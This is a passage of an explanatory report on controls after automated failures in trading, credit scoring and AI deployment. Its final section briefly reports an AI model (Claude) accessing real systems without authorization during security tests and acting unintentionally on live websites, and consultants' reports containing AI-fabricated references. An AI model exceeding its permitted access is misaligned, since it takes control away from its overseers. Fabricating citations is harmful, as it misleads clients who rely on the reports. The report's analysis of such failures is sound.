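In the end, 212 customer orders led to 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight bought about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and sold short about $3.15 billion of others, which it didn't own and would have to buy back. It lost more than $460 million, which pushed it to the edge of bankruptcy, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital’s massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013). The following July, its parent company merged with another trading firm.

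### What a limit would have saved

Knight lost $460 million in 45 minutes, or about $10 million a minute. If it had lost money at a steady rate, an automatic stop at a $20 million loss would have ended the trading after about two minutes and prevented the other $440 million in losses.

But a limit on losses might have triggered later than that. Knight's own buying helped push up some share prices, so its positions could have looked more valuable than they were until it tried to sell them. A limit on position size avoids this problem. Knight's unwanted positions totaled $6.65 billion, so they grew by an average of about $2.5 million a second, and Knight eventually lost about seven cents per dollar of those positions. The table uses these averages to estimate the loss under different limits.

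| Hard limit on unwanted positions | Time until trading stops | Approximate loss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $2 million | 1 second | $0.1 million |
| $100 million | 41 seconds | $7 million |
| $500 million | 3.4 minutes | $35 million |
| None | 45 minutes | $460 million |

Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares piled up, but had not connected it to the systems that sent orders, so exceeding it had no effect. The account also held positions from other sources, so a hard limit of $2 million might have interrupted legitimate trading too often. But even a hard limit of $500 million would have prevented more than 90% of the loss.

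Senior staff saw a large position building in the account when the market opened. Their monitoring screen didn't display the account's limit, sent no automatic alerts and lagged when trading was heavy. They also couldn't quickly tell where the positions were coming from. A hard limit would have stopped the orders and let them investigate afterwards.

Elsewhere at Knight, one trading group already had strategies that shut down automatically when their losses or profits passed a set limit.

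### The rule Knight was already under

The SEC adopted its market access rule in November 2010, and most of it applied from July 2011. The rule requires brokers to have controls that block erroneous orders and orders that would take the firm past a preset financial threshold. Brokers must review these controls every year, and the chief executive must certify that the controls comply with the rule.

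Knight reviewed its controls before the rule took effect and concluded that they complied. The reviewers mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that each one worked. They did not consider what would happen if the router malfunctioned. Their written description of the controls left out entire trading desks, and staff were still correcting it in the summer of 2012. The chief executive certified in writing that Knight had "processes" to comply, which was not what the rule required. The SEC found that the wording was an unintentional drafting error.

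Knight had also had a warning in October 2011, when a trading desk accidentally used data from a weekend test to set real prices and the firm lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight responded by restricting that system's hours, making it stop quoting prices after a trade, and adding a line to a checklist. It didn't consider whether other systems could send erroneous orders for other reasons. The Berlin students made a similar mistake, with far less at stake, when they checked more closely only for the kind of fault they had seen.

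The SEC (2013) fined Knight $12 million in its first enforcement action under the rule, less than 3% of what the accident had already cost. Knight already had a strong financial reason to prevent such an accident, so the threat of a larger fine would probably have changed little. Its managers believed their controls were adequate, much as Steven Schwartz believed ChatGPT could not invent a case.

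### Kill switches and annual self-assessments

In the United States, the SEC's settlement required Knight to hire an independent consultant to review its software development and its controls, including whether its financial limits could stop orders automatically. The European Union went further with MiFID II, a set of market rules that took effect in January 2018. The FCA's *Algorithmic Trading Compliance in Wholesale Markets* (2018), by Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, sets out what the rules require of firms that trade with algorithms:

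- limits on the value, volume and price of orders and on the number of messages a firm sends;
- a throttle that pauses an algorithm after too many repeated orders, until a person restarts it;
- a kill switch that immediately cancels all orders that haven't yet been carried out;
- tests before an algorithm goes live, including under stressed market conditions and with the exchange's own systems;
- an annual self-assessment, which senior managers must approve.

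Britain kept its own version after leaving the EU, as the law firm Charles Russell Speechlys describes.

The throttle requirement best fits Knight's accident, because Power Peg kept sending the same orders over and over. A kill switch would have helped less unless Knight's staff had known when to use it. The SEC found that they had no clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system, and they spent the 45 minutes trying to repair it while it was still trading.

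The self-assessment is the least reassuring. Knight had already assessed itself and passed.

### Citigroup's mistaken basket

On May 2, 2022, a trader at Citigroup's London-based brokerage wanted to sell a $58 million basket of European shares that followed a stock index. The trader typed 58 million into the field for index units instead of the field for dollars. Each unit was worth about $7,684, so the basket came to $444 billion. The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) describes what happened next.

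The price feed for the field that normally displayed the basket's value was down, so the software substituted a price of –1 and displayed –58,000,000. The trader was expecting to see 58 million and continued without checking the other fields, which showed the correct total.

A pop-up then listed 711 warnings, but only the first 18 were visible without scrolling. The *Final Notice* (2024) from the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises the safety of banks and large investment firms in Britain, reports that 65 were hard blocks. The rest were advisory. The trader could choose "Cancel all" or "Override soft warnings", and chose the second without reading the list. The table shows how the basket moved through the controls.

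| Control | Kind | What happened |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Limits of $2 billion and 200 million shares on each stock | Hard | Blocked 58 orders worth $248 billion |
| 646 warnings in the pop-up | Advisory | The trader overrode them all |
| Final confirmation showing $196 billion | Advisory | The trader clicked "OK" |
| Suspensions during execution | Automatic, but staff could lift them | Stopped 242 orders worth $163 billion |
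| 284 alerts about large orders, sent to monitoring staff | Advisory | Nobody escalated them |

Seven more orders failed because of missing data or closed markets. That left 42 orders worth about $25 billion. The execution algorithm was spreading its trades over the day, so it had sold only $1.4 billion of shares when the trader noticed the error and cancelled the order 14 minutes after placing it. European share indices fell sharply for a few minutes during the sale, and Citigroup lost $48 million.

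The staff assigned to monitor trading did not catch the error. The usual team was on leave, and a desk that normally watched clients' orders was covering for it. As the market fell, that desk called colleagues and searched the news to find the cause. A second team's software had filtered out 226 of the 234 suspension alerts. That team emailed the covering desk 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the order, and got no reply.

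### Hard limits compared with warnings

The automatic controls stopped more than $400 billion of orders that morning, while the advisory ones stopped none. This comparison makes hard limits look better than they are, because the regulators investigated a day when the warnings failed. No one writes a report when a trader reads a warning and cancels the order. To learn how often warnings work, Citigroup would have had to record how often traders cancelled after seeing one. Its internal auditors found in 2020 that nobody was even monitoring how often traders in the region overrode warnings in this order system.

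A better reason to doubt these warnings comes from a trader on the same desk, who told investigators after a smaller incident in November 2020 that problems with market data frequently triggered the pop-up. Traders who see the same pop-up on ordinary days learn to close it, as doctors learn to dismiss sepsis alerts that are usually false.

A shorter, clearer message might have helped, but better design has limits. The final confirmation was a single box that showed the basket's value as about $196 billion, more than 3,000 times what the trader intended, and the trader still clicked "OK".

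The desk lacked a hard limit on the total value of a basket. Citigroup's equivalent desk in New York had had one since May 2013, set at $4 billion by 2022. Both regulators conclude that the same limit in London would have stopped the whole basket. The desk did have an advisory warning for baskets over $100 million, but that morning it showed only that the total could not be calculated because market data was missing. A hard limit that relied on the same data would have stopped the basket only if it blocked any basket whose value it couldn't calculate.

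Even a working $4 billion limit would catch only enormous errors. Typing dollars into the units box multiplies an order by about 7,684, so the limit would stop that mistake for any intended trade above roughly $520,000. But if the trader had added an extra zero, the $58 million basket would have become $580 million, still under the limit. A hard limit low enough to stop that order might also block legitimate trades. Advisory warnings are useful for orders of that size, which are unusual but may be correct. The warnings should be rare enough that traders still read them.

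False stops often cost less than the accident a limit prevents. If an error like Citigroup's happened once in 20 years, preventing it would save an average of $2.4 million a year. A limit that wrongly blocked one trade a week, at $20,000 each time, would cost about $1 million a year and still be worthwhile.

Blocking an order can also create a new danger. In May 2018 a Citigroup client wanted to move 3.5 million shares from another bank, which required Citigroup to buy and sell the same number at the closing price. The exchange rejected both orders because each exceeded its €20 million limit. Citigroup's staff noticed the rejected purchase, split it in two and entered the first part before the close, but they noticed the rejected sale too late. The one-sided purchase pushed up the closing price, and Citigroup lost $2.7 million when the price fell back the next morning. A safer system would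 have linked the two orders and blocked or released both.

### How hard limits weaken

Traders couldn't override Citigroup's hard limits, but the limits could still change or disappear. The regulators' notices describe three ways this happened.

One of Citigroup's controls suspended trading in a stock if its price moved more than 5% after the order arrived. In March 2020, when COVID-19 made markets unusually volatile, staff raised the threshold to 15%. The change was meant to be temporary and was reasonable at the time, but nobody reviewed it until after the accident more than two years later. At 5%, the control would have suspended more of the mistaken orders. Citigroup could have given the higher threshold an expiry date, so that someone would have had to justify keeping it.

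Some traders also changed limits without permission. Between January 2020 and February 2021, equity derivatives traders made about 985 changes to the maximum trade size in a system that quotes prices to clients. They could do this without anyone noticing, so the limit was not really a hard one. The traders didn't know they needed a committee's approval, and only 31 of the changes raised the limit, so they don't seem to have been trying to evade the procedure.

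The third problem was a software bug. In January 2021, Citigroup switched off a redundant check in its router, and the bug caused the control against duplicate orders and the checks on volume and price to switch off too. Four months later, the router began sending orders for a single stock at about 600 a second. The exchange noticed before Citigroup's monitoring staff did, because the disabled control could not send them an alert. By the time Citigroup stopped the router, it had generated 1,066,493 orders, which would take about half an hour at that rate.

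That was nearly nine years after Knight's router did much the same thing. Citigroup had the right control and lost it through a routine change, as Knight did when it disabled Power Peg's counter in 2005. Both firms could have found the problem by sending duplicate orders through a test system after the change. The independent reviewer appointed after Citigroup's 2022 accident found that the bank tested its systems one at a time and did not follow trades from one system to the next.

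### Why Citigroup took so long

Citigroup knew its controls were weak before the accident. In August 2020 the PRA wrote to trading firms about the importance of automatic controls, including hard and soft blocks on large trades. In its self-assessment the following March, Citigroup admitted weaknesses on all 11 of the issues the PRA had raised and listed 59 actions to fix them. The accident came 13 months later. The PRA acknowledges that, during the period it investigated, the firm made considerable progress in some areas and fixed a significant majority of the problems found by its internal auditors and compliance staff.

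Citigroup completed the specific repairs within 11 days of the accident. It cut the limit on a single stock from $2 billion to $250 million on May 5, returned the price-move threshold to 5% on May 6, and added the $4 billion basket limit in London on May 13. It could have copied the basket limit from New York at any time in the previous nine years. The $48 million loss evidently prompted Citigroup to act faster than years of audits and letters had.

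The two regulators fined Citigroup a total of £61.6 million. The case was the PRA's first enforcement action under its algorithmic trading rules, according to 11KBW (2024), the chambers of a barrister who advised the regulator.

### What British regulators found in 2018 and 2025

The FCA reviewed algorithmic trading in early 2018, as the EU rules took effect. Its second review, *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (August 2025), covered ten principal trading firms, which trade with their own money.

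| | 2018 | 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Automatic limits on orders | All firms had them, but their sophistication varied greatly | All ten firms had adequate limits; at some, it was unclear who was responsible for them |
| List of algorithms in use | Some firms had only vague descriptions | Most had complete lists |
| Changes that require new testing | Firms struggled to show what counted | Most had a clear definition |
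| Records of testing and approval | Often poor | Most documented how they put algorithms into use; some lacked written testing procedures |
| Compliance staff's technical knowledge | Often too weak to challenge traders | Strong at some firms, still weak at others |

The FCA also found that self-assessments had improved, although some firms skipped parts of the rules, such as training for compliance staff. Some firms' tests used too narrow a range of market conditions.

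These results suggest that the rules had a lasting effect on firms' paperwork and procedures, but they show less about the limits themselves. Firms already had automatic limits in 2018, so finding them at all ten firms in 2025 is not new, though the judgment that they were adequate is encouraging. Some of the improvement could also come from reviewing more specialized firms. The 2018 work covered investment banks and investment managers as well as principal trading firms, and algorithms were a sideline for many of those businesses, while a principal trading firm may depend on its algorithms for nearly all its income.

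In 2025 the FCA read the firms' self-assessments and supporting documents, requested data and held meetings. These methods are good for finding an outdated policy but could easily miss a limit that a bug has switched off. The 2018 review criticized firms for setting limits far above their normal trading. Citigroup's $2 billion limit had the same problem four years later. To find such problems directly, the FCA could ask firms to run absurd orders through a copy of their systems and report how far each one got.

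The FCA asked two of the ten firms for attestations, or formal statements, to make sure they were meeting the requirements, according to its *Information on algorithmic trading controls* (2025), a reply to a public information request. An attestation makes it harder for a manager to claim ignorance later. But Knight's chief executive signed a statement about the firm's controls five months before they failed. The FCA had made no further data requests by September 2025, but it had published the review only a month earlier.

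### Preparing for the last accident

Critics of such rules can argue that each control addresses the last accident and misses the next one. Knight's response to its 2011 loss supports this argument, because a new line on a disaster recovery checklist could not stop a runaway router. Citigroup's record also supports it. The bank changed its execution system to comply with exchanges' size limits after the 2018 incident and put corrective measures in place within two days of discovering the 2021 bug, but neither repair would have stopped someone from entering a dollar amount in the wrong field.

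The objection is much weaker against limits on outcomes. A cap on Knight's unwanted positions would have worked whether the cause was old code, bad data or a careless trader, so no one would have needed to foresee the problem with Power Peg. Citigroup's $2 billion limit on a single stock was far too high and had nothing to do with confusing units and dollars, but it and the share limit still stopped more than half of the mistaken basket. After an accident, a firm should fix the cause and then ask which limit would have contained the damage if the cause had been different.

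Limits on outcomes have gaps as well. A firm may lose money slowly enough to stay under its caps. Many firms could also sell at once, each within its own limits, and cause a crash. Price bands help in the second case because they apply to the whole market.

The bands are changing. US exchanges were due to begin overnight trading on December 6, 2026, according to ABC News' *US stock markets to launch overnight trading late Sunday* (2026). Fewer people trade at night, so one mistaken order can move a price further. The regular bands don't cover those hours, and in August the SEC approved temporary ones to start the same day as overnight trading.

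The overnight bands use two prices, the day's official close and the last trade as of 7:45 p.m. The lower limit is 20% below the lower of the two, and the upper limit is 20% above the higher. If a share closes at $50 and trades at $54 that evening, it can trade overnight between $40 and $64.80. For shares that close at $1 or more, the minimum distance is $3. A $10 share can therefore move 30% in either direction, and a $3 share has no effective lower limit.

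When a share's price reaches the edge of its overnight band, trading does not pause automatically, but the share's main exchange can decide to halt it. Any such halt lasts until the overnight session ends. This avoids restarting trading when there are few buyers and sellers, but it requires someone to monitor trading overnight.

The exchanges chose 20% because private overnight trading platforms already used it, so the figure is based more on custom than on testing. In this case, they are introducing a limit before the first accident, and they plan to collect data on overnight trading and then propose permanent rules without waiting for an accident.

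## Independent review of credit scoring models

A trading firm can see within minutes that an algorithm has gone wrong. A lender may wait two years to find out that it approved a bad loan, and it rarely finds out that it turned away a good borrower. Since 2011, US bank supervisors have tried to compensate for this slow feedback through model risk management, in which people who didn't build a model test it and compare its predictions with results.

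### How lenders use credit scores

Credit bureaus such as Equifax record what people have borrowed and how they have repaid it. A scoring model turns each person's record into a number. The best-known American score, FICO, ranks people by their chance of a negative event in the next two years, anything from one missed payment to bankruptcy. Nearly all scores fall between 500 and 800, and a higher score means less risk. The score is not based on income or assets.

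*Why Do Models That Predict Failure Fail?* (Kiefer and Mayock, 2020) describes how automated lending typically works. A lender fits a model to its past loans and applies it to data from the applicant's credit file. Software then uses the result to approve or reject the application and set the interest rate. For a credit card, this can happen almost instantly.

A lender can observe repayment only among the applicants it accepts, whereas a hospital testing a sepsis model can follow every patient, flagged or not. Suppose a lender rejects 3,000 applicants a year because its model predicts that 20% of them would default. It earns $600 on each loan that is repaid and loses $5,000 on each default, so lending is profitable if fewer than about 10.7% of borrowers default. If the true rate among the rejected applicants is 8%, the lender misses out on $456,000 a year in profit that doesn't appear in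 its accounts.

The lender could test whether the model is right about rejected applicants by approving 300 of them at random. It would lose about $156,000 if the model is right and earn about $46,000 if the true default rate is 8%. A manager who trusts the model has little reason to pay for this test. Credit bureau records are cheaper evidence because they show how some rejected applicants repaid other lenders, but those lenders also selected their borrowers.

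Mistaken approvals eventually show up. If a lender makes 1,000 loans a month and judges them after two years, it makes another 24,000 before it has full results for the first month's loans. Early missed payments give some warning, but mortgages can also default much later, and the FICO score predicts these later defaults less well.

### Default models before 2008

*The Failure of Models That Predict Failure* (Rajan, Seru and Vig, 2009) examines subprime mortgages, which are loans to people with recent credit problems. Its data cover more than 90% of the subprime loans that lenders had securitized, or sold to investors in packages. Lenders securitized about 30% of new subprime loans in 1997 and almost 85% in 2006.

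A loan officer can learn things that a credit score doesn't include, such as that an applicant may soon lose her job or that an appraiser has inflated the value of a house. Economists call this soft information. It takes time to collect, and a lender that keeps the loan has good reason to spend that time. Investors who buy the loan can verify the credit score and the size of the loan relative to the house's value, but not the officer's impressions, so they won't pay extra for a careful interview. As lenders sold more of their loans, they had less reason to interview applicants carefully. Two applicants with a score of 620 then got the same loan even if an interview would have ruled one of them out.

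The interest rates fit this account. The credit score and the loan-to-value ratio explained about 3% of the variation in rates on new loans in 1997 and almost 50% by 2006.

Rajan and colleagues then fitted a default model to loans issued from 1997 to 2000 and used it to predict which later loans would default within two years. For loans issued in 2004, the model predicted that about 6% would default, but 13.9% did. The table shows how much three versions of the model underpredicted defaults on the next two years' loans, in percentage points.

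| Loans issued in | Model fitted to 1997–2000 loans | Model refitted with each later year's loans | Refitted model that also includes actual later house prices |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2005 | 14.7 | 8.3 | 4.9 |
| 2006 | 25.5 | 15.1 | 6.1 |

Falling house prices clearly caused many of the defaults, but even a model that included the later path of prices underpredicted them. The models also underpredicted defaults on loans issued from 2001 to 2004, before prices fell. Models tested on 1999 and 2000 loans to borrowers who had supplied little documentation had an average error close to zero.

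The middle column makes refitting look better than it would have been in practice. The refitted model predicted defaults on 2006 loans using two-year results for loans issued in 2005, which were not available until 2007. A lender in 2006 had complete results only for loans issued in 2004 or earlier.

These figures come from a 2009 draft. The published version, Rajan, Seru and Vig (2015), reaches the same main conclusion, that a model can fail because lenders change their behavior while the formula stays the same.

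Kiefer and Mayock doubt that securitization is the whole explanation. Using mortgages of all kinds issued from 2004 to 2016, they found that both traditional and machine-learning models became very inaccurate outside the period they were fitted to. This happened even after 2008, when the type of securitization that Rajan and colleagues studied had almost disappeared. Kiefer and Mayock argue that the link between a borrower's characteristics and the events that trigger default changes over time. Fitting the models to a mix of good and bad years generally made the traditional ones more stable but did little to stabilize the machine-learning one.

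Both explanations may be partly right. From 2003 onward, the errors in the earlier study were larger for loans with little documentation, where soft information matters most. A weaker economy alone would not obviously explain that pattern. Either way, a lender can't assume that a model that worked in one period will work in the next.

The rating agency Standard & Poor's adjusted its own model after the failure became visible. In November 2007, when subprime securities were already losing value, it raised the predicted defaults on loans without documentation by about 60%.

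### The 2011 guidance

In April 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued SR 11-7, guidance on model risk management. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), another bank supervisor, adopted it in 2017, according to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026).

The guidance asked banks to keep an inventory of their models and to have each one validated by people who had not built it and had no stake in its approval. Validation had three parts:

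- examining whether the model's design and assumptions made sense;
- monitoring whether the model kept working as customers, products and markets changed;
- comparing its predictions with what actually happened, which the guidance called outcomes analysis.

The reviewers also needed enough skill and influence to get a model changed. The guidance called this "effective challenge".

Outcomes analysis could have given a warning before 2008. The model that Rajan and colleagues fitted to 1997–2000 loans underpredicted defaults in every later year they tested, starting with 2001. A reviewer with a similar model could have seen the first underprediction in 2003, when lenders had not yet issued most of the loans that later failed. The reviewer would still have needed to persuade managers to stop making profitable loans.

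Outsiders can't easily tell how well banks followed the guidance. Supervisors generally keep their findings about individual banks confidential, and they don't publish how many models banks validated on time or how many errors the reviewers found. The Federal Reserve now describes model inventories as common industry practice, so the record-keeping seems to have lasted 15 years, but an inventory doesn't show whether anyone tested the models well.

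### The 2026 replacement

On April 17, 2026, the three supervisors replaced SR 11-7. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) keeps validation, monitoring, outcomes analysis and effective challenge, and still recommends that banks validate models they buy from vendors.

But the new guidance is looser. The supervisors expect it to matter mostly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It leaves out generative AI, on which they planned to ask for comments. It also states that "non-compliance with this guidance will not result in supervisory criticism". This may be less of a change than it sounds, because a footnote cites existing rules on the status of guidance, and supervisors can still act if poor management of models leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law. The OCC withdrew its 1997 guidance on examining credit scoring models on the same day.

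The revised guidance also judges validation by the rigor of the review rather than by the reviewers' place in the organization. This is sensible if a separate department only fills in forms, but reviewers who report to a model's builders may find it harder to reject the builders' work.

### Equifax's fixed date

On March 17, 2022, Equifax changed the code on a server that calculates credit scores for lenders. According to an order from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB, 2025), some calculations then measured time from a fixed date instead of the current one. This could distort figures such as the age of a person's oldest account. The bureau found that Equifax had put "test code" into a live system.

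According to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Assurance of Voluntary Compliance* (2024), a settlement in which Equifax denied wrongdoing, the company began investigating on March 22, five days after the change. It partly fixed the error on April 6 and finished on April 8. In *Credit Score Coding Issue Fixed*, Equifax takes credit for finding the problem, but the public documents don't explain what prompted the investigation. The company's monitoring worked fairly quickly if an internal alarm prompted it, but not if a lender had to call about odd scores.

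Lenders waited much longer to hear about the problem. In late May, National Mortgage Professional's *Equifax Telling Lenders Of Potential Errors In Credit Scores* reported that they had first heard about it a week earlier. That was about six weeks after the fix and two months after Equifax began investigating.

The error may have affected about 12% of scores, according to National Mortgage Professional's *Equifax Credit Scores Glitch Still Being Analyzed* (2022). According to the CFPB's order, more than 600,000 people's scores fell by at least ten points, including 139,000 people who lost 25 points or more. Fortune (2022) repeated a Wall Street Journal report that JPMorgan Chase, Wells Fargo and Ally Financial were among the lenders that received wrong scores.

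### Could lenders have noticed?

Comparing scores with defaults would not have helped, because the error lasted 22 days and defaults would take up to two years to appear. Watching the average score would not have helped much either. A letter to Equifax from three members of Congress, published by the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2022), cites a big bank at which 18% of applicants had scores that were wrong by an average of eight points. Even if all the errors had been in the same direction, the bank's average score would have moved by only 1.4 points, a change that could easily have other causes.

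Rechecking the calculations was more promising. Equifax reportedly told lenders that the underlying credit records were correct and only some figures derived from them were wrong. A lender with both could have calculated the age of an applicant's oldest account from its opening date and compared the result with Equifax's figure. If it had done this for 50 applicants a day and the figure was wrong for 12% of them, it would have found about six mismatches on the first day, with about a one in 600 chance of finding none. The check would have worked only on a figure that the error affected, but a short program could have checked several.

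Supervisors did little to encourage lenders to do this kind of work. Bhide (2017) quotes an FDIC guide under which examiners did not need more information about a scoring system if the lender used a bureau's generic score. The passage concerns fairness rather than accuracy, and the guidance on model risk did cover vendors' products. Still, a lender could reasonably have concluded that the bureau was responsible for its own score.

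Mortgage lenders had some protection because they usually get scores from all three national bureaus and use the middle one. If a borrower's scores are 690, 700 and 720, and the bureau reporting 700 wrongly takes off 25 points, the middle score falls only to 690. If the bureau reporting 690 makes that error instead, the middle score stays at 700. This works even when nobody suspects an error, but it doesn't protect lenders that buy only one score.

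### What changed after the Equifax error

Lenders mostly corrected individual loans. In *Equifax Coding Issue* (2022), Fannie Mae, a government-sponsored buyer of mortgages, told mortgage lenders to use corrected scores when pricing loans sold to it. Lenders did not have to reconsider their approvals, even in routine quality checks. This saved them a lot of work on loans that were probably fine, but it did not help people they had wrongly rejected, who had no loan to correct.

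The Real Deal's *Equifax error might have harmed or helped mortgage applicants* (2022) reports that some lenders considered letting rejected applicants try again, but interest rates had risen sharply by then. National Mortgage News' *Equifax settles complaint of coding error impacting scores* reports that dozens of lenders and insurers compensated customers and that Equifax offered to reimburse them. No lender seems to have announced plans to check bureau scores more closely.

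Equifax says it added controls and monitoring. Its Pennsylvania settlement requires it for four years to review and test code before release and to train developers. Orrick's *New York AG obtains $725K settlement from CRA* (2025) describes a New York settlement with similar terms.

The Pennsylvania terms require reviews only for changes "reasonably anticipated" to affect credit scores, so they could miss a change like the one in March 2022, which Equifax presumably didn't expect to send out wrong scores. The CFPB's order uses similar wording for reviews before release, but it also requires Equifax to monitor the results of any change to its systems. Monitoring is a better safeguard because it doesn't depend on someone predicting the problem.

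Testing also has to cover more than one date. If the fixed date in the faulty code was close to the day of a test, the old and new scores could have matched almost perfectly, then diverged later. Running the same credit files through the system with several dates would have exposed the error.

The bureau's order describes another Equifax coding error from March 2022, which duplicated some disputed debts in 46,400 people's files. While removing the duplicates, Equifax found 10,000 more that its systems had created since at least January 2020. Without the newer error, it might not have found them for years.

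The financial consequences came much later. The CFPB imposed a $15 million penalty in January 2025, which also covered the company's handling of consumers' disputes. In August 2026 Equifax agreed to pay $100 million to settle a class action on behalf of about 4 million people, an average of $25 each before lawyers' fees, The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026) reports. A judge gave preliminary approval on August 17, according to Orrick's *Court grants preliminary approval of $100M FCRA class settlement* (2026). The settlement came more than four years after the error, too late to prompt the original repairs, but other companies may learn from it that bad scores are expensive.

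### Wells Fargo's loan-modification tool

Wells Fargo used software to help decide whether customers facing foreclosure qualified for easier loan terms. The software overestimated attorneys' fees in some cases, which made customers who should have qualified appear ineligible.

In August 2018 Wells Fargo disclosed that the error had lasted from April 2010 to October 2015. The bank had wrongly refused about 625 customers and foreclosed on about 400 of them, according to the filing quoted in Techdirt's *Wells Fargo Admits 'Computer Glitch' May Have Contributed to 400 Foreclosures* (2018). A wider review then found related errors that had continued until April 30, 2018, when the bank introduced new controls. In November the bank raised the count to 870 wrongly refused customers and about 545 foreclosures (Fortune, 2018).

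According to the bank's own filing, quoted in Gibbs Law Group's *Wells Fargo Revises Estimate*, an internal review found the original error. By that account, the bank caught the error only after more than five years, and customers learned of it nearly three years after the bank had corrected it. In December 2022, however, the CFPB found that Wells Fargo had improperly denied thousands of loan modifications over at least seven years and had known of the problem for years before addressing it. That finding covers many more denials than the bank's 870, so it probably includes other errors.

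A small random check might have found the fee error much sooner. If 1% of refusals were wrong and a reviewer recalculated 50 refusals a year from the original bills, the chance of finding at least one error would be about 39% in the first year and 94% over five and a half years. Recalculating 300 a year would raise the first-year chance to 95%. At an hour each, that would take 300 hours, which is little compared with the harm of even a few wrongful foreclosures. The reviewer would have to use the original bills, because repeating the calculation with the software's own fee estimate would reproduce the mistake.

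The 2011 guidance was in force for most of this time, but it isn't clear whether Wells Fargo treated the tool as a model under it, or whether anyone independent validated the tool. The 2026 version defines a model as a "complex" method and excludes simple arithmetic and rule-based software with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind it. Adding up attorneys' fees is arithmetic, so a bank could now more easily treat that calculation as outside the definition. Supervisors expect banks to choose suitable controls for such tools, but a review of the bank's models could miss the step that went wrong.

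### The Apple Card complaints

In November 2019 the software developer David Heinemeier Hansson complained on Twitter that his Apple Card credit limit was 20 times his wife's, although they filed joint tax returns and she had the higher credit score. Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak described a similar gap in his household. The complaints spread widely, and New York's Department of Financial Services investigated Goldman Sachs, the bank that issued the card.

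The department published its report in March 2021, after analyzing data on nearly 400,000 applicants from New York. It found no unlawful discrimination against women. Spouses who share money can have very different credit histories, for example if one holds the accounts and the other is only an authorized user. The department did criticize the bank's customer service and the lack of transparency in its decisions.

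To show whether a lender treats women worse than men with the same credit history, a reviewer has to compare many applicants who are alike in the ways the lender may lawfully consider. Comparing two spouses isn't enough. If Goldman Sachs had abandoned its model in the week of the complaints, it might have replaced it with a less accurate one for no good reason. The department's finding covered only whether the bank had broken fair lending law, not whether each credit limit matched the customer's ability to repay.

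Wells Fargo's customers had a much worse problem, but it attracted far less attention. A customer who was denied easier loan terms probably couldn't see that the bank's software had overestimated a fee, and had no spouse with a different result for comparison. Publicity depends partly on what customers can see, so a lender that investigates only public complaints will miss many of its errors.

### Does supervision keep people checking?

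Supporters of independent review can point out that it doesn't depend on anyone remembering 2008. A bank with a validation team employs people to test models even when nothing has gone wrong lately, and supervisors who ask for the team's reports give managers a reason to keep paying for it. Independent review therefore addresses the fading attention that Haunschild and colleagues found in drug companies.

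Skeptics can reply that banks may satisfy supervisors with paperwork alone. Wells Fargo's fee errors continued for seven years after regulators issued SR 11-7. Knight Capital's written review of its trading controls did not prevent its 2012 loss either.

These failures don't show how well the guidance works, because the public rarely hears about a faulty model that a reviewer stopped before launch. The guidance may have prevented hundreds of errors or almost none. It has probably kept validation teams and inventories in place, and it is likely to work better against outdated statistics than against faulty code. Comparing predictions with defaults can reveal that a model has stopped working, and would have done so before 2008, but catching the errors at Equifax and Wells Fargo required someone to recalculate individual results.

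Supervisors could test a bank's validation team by asking the bank to plant 20 known faults in copies of its models, including a fixed date and an inflated fee, and counting how many the team found. If the team found 14, its true catch rate could plausibly be between about 46% and 88%, so supervisors would need to pool results from several banks.

The 2026 revision also makes it possible to test whether supervision kept banks validating their models. Supervisors could compare how often banks just below and just above $30 billion in assets did so before and after April 2026. If the smaller banks cut back and the larger ones didn't, pressure from supervisors was probably keeping the practice going. If both cut back, the promise not to criticize banks may be the reason, though budgets or new technology could also explain it. If neither did, banks may have come to value the checks for their own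 sake, or may not have rewritten their policies yet.

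## AI deployment: responses to recent failures and rules on incidents

Supervisors ask large banks how they test their models. Most companies that deploy generative AI have no such supervisor, so after a public failure they decide for themselves what to change and how long to keep the change. In 2025 and 2026, a consulting firm, an online retailer and an AI developer faced that decision.

| Failure | What changed | Kind of change | Last public word on its status |
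| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Deloitte reports with fake references, 2025 and 2026 | Refunds and corrections | Repair of individual reports | Western Australia still seeking its refund in October 2026 |
| Disruption at Amazon Web Services, December 2025 | A colleague must review access to live systems | Required approval | In place in early 2026 |
| Outages on Amazon's shopping site, March 2026 | New guidance and, reportedly, 90 days of slower changes to critical systems | Instruction and temporary procedure | The 90 days should have ended around June 2026 |
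| Claude's unauthorized access to real systems during security tests, disclosed July 2026 | No internet access by default, and automatic blocking | Hard limit | In force at the end of August 2026 |
| Claude's unintended actions on real websites, disclosed October 2026 | No live web access in internal evaluations | Hard limit | In force in October 2026 |

### Deloitte's references

In 2025 Deloitte agreed to refund part of the A$440,000 that Australia's federal government had paid for a report with AI-generated errors. That November, *Deloitte allegedly cited AI-generated research in a million-dollar report* (Paoli, 2025) described fake studies attributed to real researchers in a Deloitte healthcare report for a Canadian province. In October 2026 critics found invented references in a third Deloitte report, on merging three universities in Western Australia. The state had paid A$166,000 for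 it. According to *WA seeks Deloitte refund over flawed AI-aided report* (Stanciuc, 2026), journalists then found wrong sums in the appendix, including a total of A$399 million for two costs that add up to A$659 million.

Deloitte called the references minor errors and agreed to correct the report. The state says it was told that the errors don't affect the findings. The correction applies to one document, and no change in how Deloitte checks its references is publicly known. The state's website dates the third report to 2025, so Deloitte may have written it before the federal refund. The report therefore doesn't prove that the firm ignored the first failure.

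Other consulting firms had similar trouble. Moon's *A report on the benefits of AI* (2026) covers a 2025 KPMG paper that was reportedly full of AI errors. TechRadar's *PwC left red-faced after being caught using AI hallucinations and fake citations* describes fabricated citations in PwC reports from 2024 to 2026. As with court filings, nobody has counted the reports without fake references, so these cases can't show whether consultants became more careful.

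Deloitte had disclosed in the Western Australian report that it used generative AI to gather research, which gave the state a reason to check the references before paying. If one reference in ten is fake, an official who looks up 20 at random has an 88% chance of finding at least one fake. At ten minutes each, this takes a little over three hours. A contract could require this check before payment.

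### Amazon's outages

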